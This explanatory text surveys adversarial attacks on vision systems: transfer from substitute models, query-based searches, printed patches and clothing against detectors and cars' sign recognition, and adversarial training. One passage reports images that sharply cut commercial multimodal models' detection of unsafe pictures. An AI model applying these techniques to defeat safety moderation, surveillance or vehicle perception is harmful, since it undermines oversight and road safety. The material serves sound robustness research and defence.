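Researchers call the stand-in model a substitute. The attacker needs white-box access only to the substitute. Many trained networks are free to download, and an attacker who finds none suitable can train one. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes earlier work in which Papernot and others trained a substitute on the target's answers to their queries.

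The success of an adversarial example on a model other than the one it was made on is called transfer, and it doesn't require the two models to have nearly the same gradient. Take the cat and dog example again, with 150,528 weights of size 0.001 and a gap of 2 between the logits. A change of 16 grey levels that matches the sign of every weight shifts the gap by about 9.4. Suppose the attacker copies the signs from a substitute, and they match the target's signs at a share p of the positions. The matching positions push the gap one way and the rest push it back, so the shift is

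$$(2p-1)\times 9.4$$

This reaches 2 when p is about 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from guessing. A modest resemblance between the models is therefore enough, provided the attacker is allowed to change the pixels by this much.

Two networks trained on similar photographs probably do resemble each other this much, because training rewards both for using the same fragile patterns. Nakkiran's attack that avoided fooling ten other networks supports this explanation, because its images almost never transferred.

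An attack can also fit the substitute too closely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a limit of 16/255. The table shows how often ResNet-50, the substitute in every row, and three other networks mislabeled the altered images. VGG-16 is convolutional, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

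| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, on four convolutional substitutes | 99.4% | 100% (a substitute here) | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| OPS, with random variations of image and substitute | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

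Ten small steps fooled ResNet-50 itself more often than one large step but fooled every other network less often, because the extra steps exploited details of ResNet-50's own weights. Momentum, which mixes each new gradient with the earlier ones, smooths out some of these details. The success rates include any images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. There can't be many of these for ViT, since the weakest attack on it succeeded only 7.5 per cent of the time.

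Ensembles of substitutes help for a similar reason. Suppose each substitute's gradient is the sum of a part that all the models share and a part specific to that model. Averaging the gradients of K substitutes keeps the shared part, while the specific parts partly cancel and shrink by a factor of √K if they are independent. Four substitutes would halve them. In practice they aren't independent, and four convolutional networks may share properties that a transformer lacks. Diversity among the substitutes also matters: "ghost networks", which imitate an ensemble by randomly disabling parts of one network, misled ViT only 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 32.2 per cent for four real networks.

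An attacker with only one substitute can vary the image instead. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) averaged the gradient at each step over 20 randomly distorted copies of the image, as if photographed from different angles. This averaging filters out perturbations that work only when they line up exactly with one network's features. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, perspective distortion raised the success rate against ConViT, a transformer, from 13.7 to 49.3 per cent, and mixing in simpler distortions raised it to 54.3 per cent. The full attack took 0.74 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

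Ensembles also help against detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one area, on two detectors and pasted it into photographs shown to a third, SSD. SSD's average precision was 32.1 with this patch, 37.5 with an older patch made on one detector, and 56.9 with a plain grey patch. The two adversarial patches also differ in other ways, so the ensemble may not explain the whole gain. This digital test is much easier than one on a commercial vehicle, where the pattern has to work through a camera and unknown software.

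### From convolutional networks to transformers and chatbots

Images made on one convolutional network almost always mislead others. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, Liang and colleagues' strongest stand-alone attack succeeded at least 98.5 per cent of the time against three other convolutional classifiers, and between 58.5 and 86.9 per cent of the time against four transformers. With four convolutional substitutes, the rates against transformers rose to between 80.1 and 97.3 per cent, so switching to a transformer gives little protection at this limit. The OPS attack from the table above does better still from a single substitute, though its exact rate against ViT is uncertain, since Liang and colleagues measured 79.5 per cent and Wang and colleagues measured 90.6.

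Similarity between architectures doesn't fully explain how well attacks transfer. When Wang and colleagues used ViT as the substitute, one attack misled VGG-16, a convolutional network, 79.7 per cent of the time, but misled PiT, which is a transformer like ViT, only 68.3 per cent of the time. VGG-16 may be easier to fool. An attacker who knows the target's architecture can choose a similar substitute, but may not need that knowledge if the target is easy to fool.

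Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Different networks may all stop classifying an image as a dog but give it different new labels. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, one targeted attack produced its chosen label every time on ResNet-50, but 6.2 per cent of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9 per cent on ViT. The best transformation-based attack reached 80.5 per cent on VGG-16 and 41.5 per cent on ViT. It is therefore easier for someone to avoid being recognised than to make a system mistake them for a specific person.

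There is less evidence about multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text. Liang and colleagues altered 100 images using ResNet-50 and asked three commercial models to name the main object. With the strongest combination of methods, GPT-4o answered wrongly on 75 images, Claude-3.5 on 82 and Qwen2-VL on 81. They report no error rate for the unaltered images, and a model that calls a robin a "bird" might fail this test without any attack. But GPT-4o's error rate ranged from 51 to 75 per cent depending on the attack, so the perturbations probably caused at least some of the errors. Images altered using a convolutional network can probably mislead multimodal models, but the test was small and the models are now old.

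The strongest recent results use transformers as substitutes. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered each photograph until its internal representations in three versions of CLIP resembled those of an unrelated target picture. They compared representations from several late layers and penalised perturbations that worked much better on some substitutes than on others. They then asked ten commercial models to describe the altered photographs. A separate language model scored how similar each description was to the same commercial model's description of the target picture, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

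The average success rate was 77.1 per cent, with rates of 77.2 per cent on GPT 5.4, 81.6 on Claude 4.6 and 80.9 on Gemini 3.1. An older attack with the same three substitutes averaged 36.2 per cent, so a low transfer rate may only mean that nobody has tried a better attack yet. Tightening the limit on the change from 16/255 to 8/255 cut the average on six of the models from 81.4 to 47.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues also tested moderation, where the model has to recognise unsafe pictures. The attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably help.

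These models probably fail on the same images because of their image encoders. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined different image encoders with the same language model and found that adversarial images transferred well within a family of encoders but poorly between families. Nie and colleagues found much broader transfer, possibly because the encoders in the 2026 paper were trained to resist attacks and its adversarial images were made with more ordinary methods.

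### Searching with scores

Transfer always involves some luck, because the attacker never sees how the target responds until the end. If the target returns a score for every label, an attacker can measure its gradient directly. The simplest method, finite differences, raises one pixel value by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

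Here e is the vector with a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere. Each pixel value takes two queries, so estimating one gradient for a 224-by-224 colour picture takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries. Ten steps of projected gradient descent would take about three million queries.

An attacker can save queries by changing all the pixels at once in random directions. Let each direction u contain a random +1 or −1 for every pixel value. Two queries show how fast the loss changes along u, and averaging over m directions gives an estimate of the gradient:

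$$\hat g=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+h\,u_k)-L(x-h\,u_k)}{2h}\,u_k$$

The estimate is right on average but noisy. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is about √(m/(m+d)), where m is the number of directions tested and d is the number of pixel values. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, testing 100 directions takes 200 queries and gives a similarity of only 0.026. That is still ten times the typical similarity of a random guess, and a weakly aligned change can do a lot of damage when it is spread over so many values. Accepting this poor estimate saves many queries, since a similarity of 0.5 would take about 100,000.

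The attacker can also reduce the number of unknowns by dividing the picture into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and changing each colour channel of a tile by a single amount. This leaves 588 numbers to measure instead of 150,528. Finite differences then take 1,176 queries, but the method ignores any pattern finer than a tile.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients. The attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which changes every colour channel by the maximum allowed amount, up or down at random. It then picks a random square, sets the change in each colour channel there to plus or minus the maximum, and queries the model. If the correct label's lead over the runner-up has shrunk, the attack keeps the new change. Otherwise it discards it. The squares start at about 5 per cent of the picture's area, roughly 50 by 50 pixels here,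 and shrink as the search goes on.

Changing square blocks of pixels works well against convolutional networks because their filters are small and square. A 3-by-3 filter fits entirely inside a 10-by-10 block of changed pixels in 64 positions, and inside a 4-by-25 strip of the same area in 46. If the hundred changed pixels were scattered, there would usually be no such position. On ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels at random places.

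With a limit of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, and at most 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack failed on 0.3 per cent of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It used an average of 197 queries for Inception v3, 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was 1, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half the images. The average attack on ResNet-50 took about a four-thousandth of the queries that finite differences need for a single gradient.

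Random search can beat white-box attacks when a model's gradients are misleading. On a digit classifier trained to resist a different kind of attack, projected gradient descent with 100 restarts left robust accuracy at 36.0 per cent. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random-search attack reduced it to 2.4 per cent using only the model's scores.

### Searching with labels alone

Many systems return only the winning label. A small change to an image usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that attacks on these systems must therefore search near the decision boundary, where a small change can switch the label.

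Boundary Attack, which Brendel and others published in 2018, starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else. It tries random steps that bring this image closer to the original and keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. After enough steps, the image looks like the original but still has the wrong label. The method wastes many queries because it makes no use of the steps it discards.

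Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use those failures. Each round has three stages:

- A binary search between the current image and the original finds the boundary. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the distance.
- The attack tries at least a hundred tiny random steps from that point. It adds up the steps that give a wrong label and subtracts those that give the correct one. The total points roughly away from the correct label's region, like a gradient.
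- It moves in that direction, halving the move until the label is wrong, and starts again.

The estimate works only close to the boundary. Farther away, all hundred steps would give the same answer and their sum would be mostly noise. Chen and colleagues measured the median Euclidean length of the perturbation on 100 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-50 as the target:

| Attack and aim | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
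|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

A change of length 0.8, spread evenly over the picture, alters each pixel value by about half a grey level, and a change of length 11.0 alters each by about seven. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached a chosen label with a change of length 0.96, so hiding everything except the label made targeted attacks much harder, even with 20,000 queries.

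Newer methods often look for the direction in which the original image can be moved the shortest distance before its label changes. They use a binary search to find that distance for any given direction. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines queries with transfer by using substitute models to suggest promising directions. *GuidedRay* (2026) uses no substitute but starts from one or more pictures to which the target model already gives the desired label.

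Researchers now usually set a query budget and a perturbation size limit in advance. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) counts an attack as failed if it finds no valid adversarial image within the budget. Such a failure is only weak evidence that a larger budget or a better search would also fail, because finding one error is far easier than ruling out all of them.

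### Rate limits, hidden scores and query histories

A provider can limit how many queries each user sends. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, one finite-difference gradient would take 2 hours 47 minutes, but 20,000 label-only queries would take 11 minutes and 73 score-based queries about two and a half seconds. Such a limit mainly stops the least efficient attacks. A cap of a few hundred queries a day would slow label-only attacks considerably unless the attacker could open many accounts, but it would also restrict honest customers and auditors.

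Hiding the scores has a larger measured effect. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 queries. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, had reduced the median change only to 0.057 after 1,000 queries, so it would have needed slightly more to meet the same limit. The two experiments used different samples of pictures, and newer label-only attacks probably need fewer queries, but the comparison suggests that hiding scores multiplied the number of queries by about a hundred for these attacks. The increase is still only a thousand or so automated requests. Hiding scores also prevents users from seeing when the model is unsure.

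The third option is to look for suspicious sequences of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) observes that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. A provider that stores recent images and compares each new one with them could notice such a sequence and block the account before the attack succeeds. This should work best against long boundary walks from a single account. The provider has much less evidence when a score-based attack succeeds after 11 queries or an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts. Ordinary use can also look suspicious, because successive frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical.

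None of these measures does much against transfer attacks. Nie and colleagues sent no queries to the target models while making their images, so the first suspicious image a provider could have seen was the finished attack.

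## Printed patterns in front of real cameras

Someone who walks or drives past a camera usually can't edit the image file, but can put a printed pattern in front of the lens. The printer, the lens and the camera's software each change the pattern before it reaches the network. Printed patterns still fool networks, including the network in at least one commercial car, but much less reliably than digital tests suggest.

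### Between the printer and the network

An attacker who prints a pattern gives up on making it invisible. An adversarial patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it covers only a small area. In the linear model with 150,528 weights of size 0.001, changing every pixel value by two grey levels moved the score by 1.18. If the covered pixels were mid-grey, a patch could change each value by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, so changing about 2,360 values, or 1.6 per cent of the picture, would move the score as far. Strong changes also survive printing better, because a difference of two grey levels would usually be lost among the errors of the ink, the light and the sensor.

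Distance removes detail. A flat patch of width W at distance D, turned by an angle θ away from the camera, has a width in pixels of about

$$w=\frac{F\,W\cos\theta}{D}$$

where F is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. With F = 1,000, a patch 24 centimetres wide is 240 pixels across at one metre but only 24 at ten metres. Turning it by 60 degrees halves that to 12. If the software then shrinks each frame to a third of its width, the patch at ten metres reaches the network as a square of 8 by 8 pixels, or a strip 4 pixels wide if it is turned. Any fine texture in the design is gone.

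Colours change as well. Printers can't produce every colour a screen can, shade darkens the pattern and glossy surfaces reflect the sky. The camera adds noise, corrects the colours and compresses the picture. Cloth also wrinkles, which bends the pattern differently with the wearer's every step.

### Averaging over simulated conditions

The standard way to prepare a pattern for all this is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, credit to a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye and others. Instead of optimising the patch on one fixed picture, the attacker pastes it into many pictures under randomly chosen conditions and minimises the average result. With the notation of Zhu and colleagues for the pasting step, the objective is

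$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;\tau\sim\mathcal T}\Big[L\big(f(\mathcal A(x,p,\tau))\big)\Big]$$

Here p is the patch, x is a photograph from the collection 𝒟, and τ is one set of conditions, such as a size, an angle and a brightness, drawn from the range 𝒯. The operation 𝒜 pastes the patch into the photograph under those conditions, f is the model, and L is whatever the attacker wants to reduce, such as the detector's confidence that it has found a person. Nobody can compute the average over all possible conditions, so the attacker draws K random examples at each step and follows their average gradient:

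$$p\leftarrow p-\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_p\,L\big(f(\mathcal A(x_k,p,\tau_k))\big)$$

This requires white-box access to the target or to a substitute, and a simulated camera simple enough for the backward pass to continue through it. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, rotate, scale and distort the picture, multiply it by a random brightness b, add random noise η and cut off any value outside the range 0 to 1:

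$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\big(b\cdot\mathrm{transform}(x)+\eta,\;0,\;1\big)$$

Suppose a detector reports a person whenever its confidence is above 0.5, and the attacker considers only two conditions, facing the camera and turned away from it. One pattern lowers the confidence to 0.05 when the wearer faces the camera but only to 0.90 when the wearer turns away, an average of 0.475. A second pattern lowers it to 0.35 and 0.45, an average of 0.40. EOT would select the second pattern, which hides the wearer in both positions. But it would select a third pattern that gives 0.02 and 0.70 over either of these, because the average is 0.36, even though this pattern fails whenever the wearer turns away. EOT improves average performance, so the pattern it selects can still fail every time under a particular condition.

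Attackers often add penalties for colours that a printer can't produce and for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The evidence that these help is mixed. In Yuan and Zhang's experiments, neither penalty made much difference to where a patch worked. When Zhu and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty, their patch became weaker against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, whose average precision rose from 29.3 to 37.8. Average precision hardly changed on two other detectors. Zhu and colleagues say that the penalty helps patches in the physical world, but these figures come from digital tests.

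### From spectacle frames to T-shirts

Adversarial patterns can still fool a network after they are printed. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and others printed patterned spectacle frames that made face-recognition networks fail to recognize the wearer or mistake them for someone else. In 2017 Tom Brown and others introduced the adversarial patch, a sticker that made classifiers label an image "toaster" when it was placed beside another object. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and others put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign.

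Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* names Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé of KU Leuven as the researchers behind a 2019 patch that targeted the next kind of system, person detectors. The success of such patches depends heavily on the detector, so the World Economic Forum (2019) overstated the result when it told readers that they could print the patch, hang it round their necks and become invisible to automatic surveillance cameras. When Yan and colleagues compared newer designs with an early hand-held patch of this type, the early patch cut YOLOv2's average precision to 5.7 per cent of its normal level, but Faster R-CNN's to 39.4 per cent.

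Researchers designing adversarial clothing then added simulated wrinkles to the optimisation. One such T-shirt fooled YOLOv2 in 57 per cent of video frames, compared with 18 per cent for the best earlier method. A detector running on every frame would still have found the wearer in the other 43 per cent.

Some garments add false objects instead of hiding a real one. The Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras* describes Hyperface, a 2016 textile by the artist Adam Harvey and Hyphen-Labs, whose abstract pattern a computer would interpret as eyes and mouths. It also covers Kate Rose's clothing, which feeds false readings to licence-plate cameras. Adding false objects is usually easier than hiding a real one, because a single false detection may be enough.

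### How far away, and from what angle?

Yuan and Zhang built AdvScene, published in May 2026, to test how a patch performs from viewpoints other than the one used to design it. They photographed seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and made a three-dimensional model of each scene. They designed a patch for each object from one viewpoint, placed it in the three-dimensional model, and also printed it and stuck it on the real object. Each scene has about 305 photographs on average. They attacked a vision transformer, not a convolutional network, and had white-box access to it. An attempt succeeded only if the transformer gave the attacker's chosen label.

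| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

These are the success rates of the real printed patches, which averaged 45.3 per cent. At less than a metre, the patches almost never worked at steep angles. Beyond three metres, their success rate was below 25 per cent even with little or no angle. The 66.9 per cent for steep angles at medium distance doesn't fit the pattern. Yuan and Zhang don't explain it or report how many photographs each group contains, so a few easy objects or camera positions may account for it.

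Many researchers paste a distorted copy of the patch onto a photograph instead of printing it. For the close, steep-angle group, this method predicted a success rate of 59.9 per cent, but the real rate was 0.2 per cent. A flat overlay can keep the pattern legible in a view where a real patch would be foreshortened or partly out of sight. Success rates measured only with digital overlays are therefore likely to be too high for steep views.

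AdvScene did much better there, predicting a rate of zero. Overall, it predicted 46.0 per cent against a real rate of 45.3 per cent, which Yuan and Zhang describe as 99.3 per cent consistency. But this compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond three metres and within 15 degrees, AdvScene predicted 42.2 per cent, while the real rate was 24.7 per cent. Yuan and Zhang therefore concentrated on near and medium distances in their larger, fully rendered experiment.

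That experiment covered 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 views of each. Patches made without EOT hardly worked once the view changed. Most of the benefit of EOT came from simulating changes in position, size and perspective, while simulating only blur, noise and compression gave almost none. Larger patches generally worked more often, but they too became less effective at unfavourable distances and angles. In the driving scenes, success fell faster and less evenly because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The experiment did not include changing light, bad weather or motion blur, which would probably reduce success further.

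The two patch papers of April 2026 contain less physical evidence than their titles suggest. Yan and colleagues designed a patch to lower the detector's confidence in each person, push the bounding boxes away from the person, and disrupt the step that deletes duplicate boxes. In digital tests on pedestrian photographs, patches tested on the detector they were designed on cut average precision to 6.2 per cent of normal for YOLOv5, 7.0 per cent for YOLOv9 and 28.4 per cent for Faster R-CNN.

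In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials per combination. Yan and colleagues give the success rates only in a chart. They say the patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at half a metre, and describe it as consistently successful from the front and "acceptable" at 30 degrees. They also call 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, which is hard to accept for a camera on a pole or a building. The patch would have to be 1.6 metres wide to cover as many pixels at ten metres as at 1.5.

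Zhu and colleagues report high physical success rates for their patch against road-scene detectors, but they support this with example pictures and give no distances, angles or figures for the rates. The pictures show that the effect can survive printing, but not how often it does.

### Road signs and four commercial cars

A commercial product is a harder target than a detector in a laboratory, because the attacker doesn't know the model and the network is only one part of the system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first large-scale test on such systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands, but don't say which model produced which result. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit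 signs, including one that recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

Wang and colleagues chose three published sticker attacks, from 2018, 2019 and 2022, that had already transferred between academic detectors in physical tests. All three aim to hide a real sign from the detector. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. Against the detectors they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of the time, close to or above the original rates of 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent. Weak copies are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

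They made each attack twice, once with YOLOv5 as the substitute and once with Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two substitutes and five functions give 30 combinations. They drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect on any drive. The other two worked on all three drives, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. In the original papers, the three attacks had transferred to other detectors 18.9, 46.1 and 89.8 per cent of the time, an average of 51.6 per cent. Those rates were a poor guide to how the attacks would perform on the cars. The 2022 attack had the highest rate but never worked, and one of the two successes came from the 2018 stickers, which had the lowest rate.

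Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, on which two of the six sticker designs worked every time and the other four never did. None of the six worked on that car's speed-limit function. A design picked at random would probably have failed, but for a safety auditor the low average matters less than the fact that an attacker who could test all six on that model would have found one that reliably hid a stop sign.

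Three drives per combination are too few to rule out a design that works half the time, since it would still fail all three in one case out of eight. But the 84 failed drives together show that success was rare under these conditions. The low speed may have made the signs harder to hide than they would be on a road. A car covers the last 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 miles an hour and in less than 4 seconds at 30, so the test cars had roughly six times as long to recognise each sign.

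Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because they counted all sales by five brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumed that each brand uses much the same system in all its cars.

### When one detection is enough

Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars store what they detect. They kept each car stationary, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the removed sign. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most, but these systems kept it until the car had passed the sign's position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

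With such a memory, someone who wants to hide a sign has to defeat the detector at every moment when it could recognise the sign. Someone who wants the car to register a false sign has to succeed only once. Let h be the chance of hiding the sign at any one moment, a the chance of producing a false sign at any one moment, and m the number of moments. If the moments are independent, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=h^m\qquad P(\text{false sign registers})=1-(1-a)^m$$

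Suppose there are 20 moments. Stickers that hide the sign 95 per cent of the time at each moment hide it for the whole approach 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). A poster that produces a false sign only 5 per cent of the time at each moment registers 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). To hide a sign on half of all approaches, the stickers would have to work at 96.6 per cent of moments. Wang and colleagues use two to five moments in their examples. With five moments and a success rate of 50 per cent at each, hiding works 3 per cent of the time and a false sign registers 97 per cent of the time.

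Independence is a strong assumption, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same picture, and stickers that fool the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. If the outcome were the same at all 20 moments, hiding would succeed 95 per cent of the time and the false sign 5 per cent. A real approach probably falls somewhere between this case and full independence. The one car that the stickers fooled also had the memory, and they fooled it on all three drives. If the stickers had a 95 per cent chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, they would succeed on all three drives less than 5 per cent of the time, so either the moments were strongly linked or those stickers worked nearly perfectly.

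To see how memory affects published success rates, Wang and colleagues reprinted the attacks and tested them outdoors against academic detectors at distances up to 30 metres. They then multiplied the success rates along the approach to estimate the chance of hiding the sign throughout. For each kind of access, the first column shows the usual average over distances, and the second shows this estimate.

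| Attack | White-box, average | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 stickers | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 stickers | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the white-box test, the 2018 stickers hid the sign every time at 25 to 30 metres but only 10 per cent of the time at 5 to 10 metres. The average was 56.8 per cent, but a car that remembers the signs it has detected would almost always recognise this one before reaching it. EOT has the same weakness because it also optimises average success. A car would register a false sign made by the 2019 method an estimated 87.6 per cent of the time with white-box access and 64.2 per cent by transfer. These rates were calculated from results on academic detectors, because Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the four cars.

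The estimates also depend on how long a detector needs to recognise and store a sign. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. If storing takes a full second, the detector has about two chances to store the sign, and an attack that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on each chance hides the sign on 89 per cent of approaches. If storing takes a twentieth of a second, the detector has about 45 chances, and the same attack hides the sign on only 10 per cent of approaches. The experiment with the standing cars showed only that one second is enough, and Wang and colleagues averaged their estimates over the whole range from a twentieth of a second to a full second.

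Memory alone can't explain why the sticker attacks failed on the cars. The car without memory recognised stop signs despite all six sticker designs, and the only car that any design fooled had memory. Wang and colleagues say only that memory may be one major factor. Poor transfer to unfamiliar networks is probably another, but nobody can separate the two without access to the cars' software.

### noRecognition and other recent patterns

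A patterned car attracted wide attention in August 2026, when Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, presented a project called noRecognition at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, which makes car videos, had wrapped a small Toyota in one of the project's patterns and tested whether a Flock Safety camera would still detect it. Flock Safety supplies licence-plate readers to US police forces. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told a reporter, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) made an equally strong claim in its title.

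The video came out some weeks later, and the result was weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera detected the unwrapped car with more than 90 per cent confidence and also detected it with the whole body wrapped. At some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows. The driver then couldn't see out of them, and the car was extremely easy for people to notice.

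This shows that one fully covered car failed to trigger one camera. Measuring a success rate would require many passes at different speeds and in different light. The pattern may not have been responsible, because a car without visible windows looks less like a car whatever is printed on it. To isolate the pattern's effect, the test needed a second car, or a second run, with plain material over the same areas. Zhu and colleagues included such a control in their digital tests, where plain grey and white patches did much less damage than the adversarial one.

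Swearingen's larger numbers come from digital tests. He says he has run about 31 million over the past year, using a model that learns by trial and error to paint patterns, and that its patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. TechSpot adds that these include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. An open-source component may behave differently inside a product, where the company has probably retrained it and combined it with other software. The number of tests is not a success rate, and a search that long can easily find patterns that exploit quirks of the particular models it runs on.

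Defeating 11 detectors also doesn't mean that one pattern defeats them all. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen describes beating a single model as "a solved problem for me" and says he is still looking for one pattern that works across many. This account is plausible and fits the wider evidence on transfer. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but sees "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". The project has begun to sell T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters, each with its own pattern, but there is no published success rate for any of them on a deployed camera.

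The artist Simon Weckert makes a narrower claim for a shirt he designed in response to new police cameras in Berlin. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera running YOLO, which drew a box round him and labelled him a person. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. The repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, although Koebler doesn't mention trying an ordinary shirt. Weckert says he can't promise the same result on the Berlin cameras, because the police won't say which software they use.

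Both designers expect they will have to keep changing their patterns. Weckert plans a new one for each new version of YOLO. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the project's website so that camera operators can't use them to train their models.

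## Training for robustness and proving it

Swearingen has good reason to worry that camera operators will train on his patterns, since training on attacks is the standard defence. A developer can generate attacks during training and then test how often new ones succeed, but the results hold only for the attacks tested. The alternative is to prove that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer. These limits are usually small, and the model is less accurate on ordinary pictures than one trained on attacks.

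### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it low on the worst altered versions of those images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_W(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

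Here f is the network with weights W. The attacker chooses the perturbation δ to raise the loss, and the developer chooses the weights to lower it again. For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual recipe for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255. For each batch of images, the computer

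- adds a random perturbation within the limit,
- takes ten gradient steps of size 2/255 that raise the loss, and
- updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

Adversarial training has to repeat the attack for every batch because the weights keep changing, and a perturbation computed for earlier weights may no longer cause an error.

In the linear model the inner maximum has an exact formula. If w·x is the correct label's lead, the worst perturbation reduces it to

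$$w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

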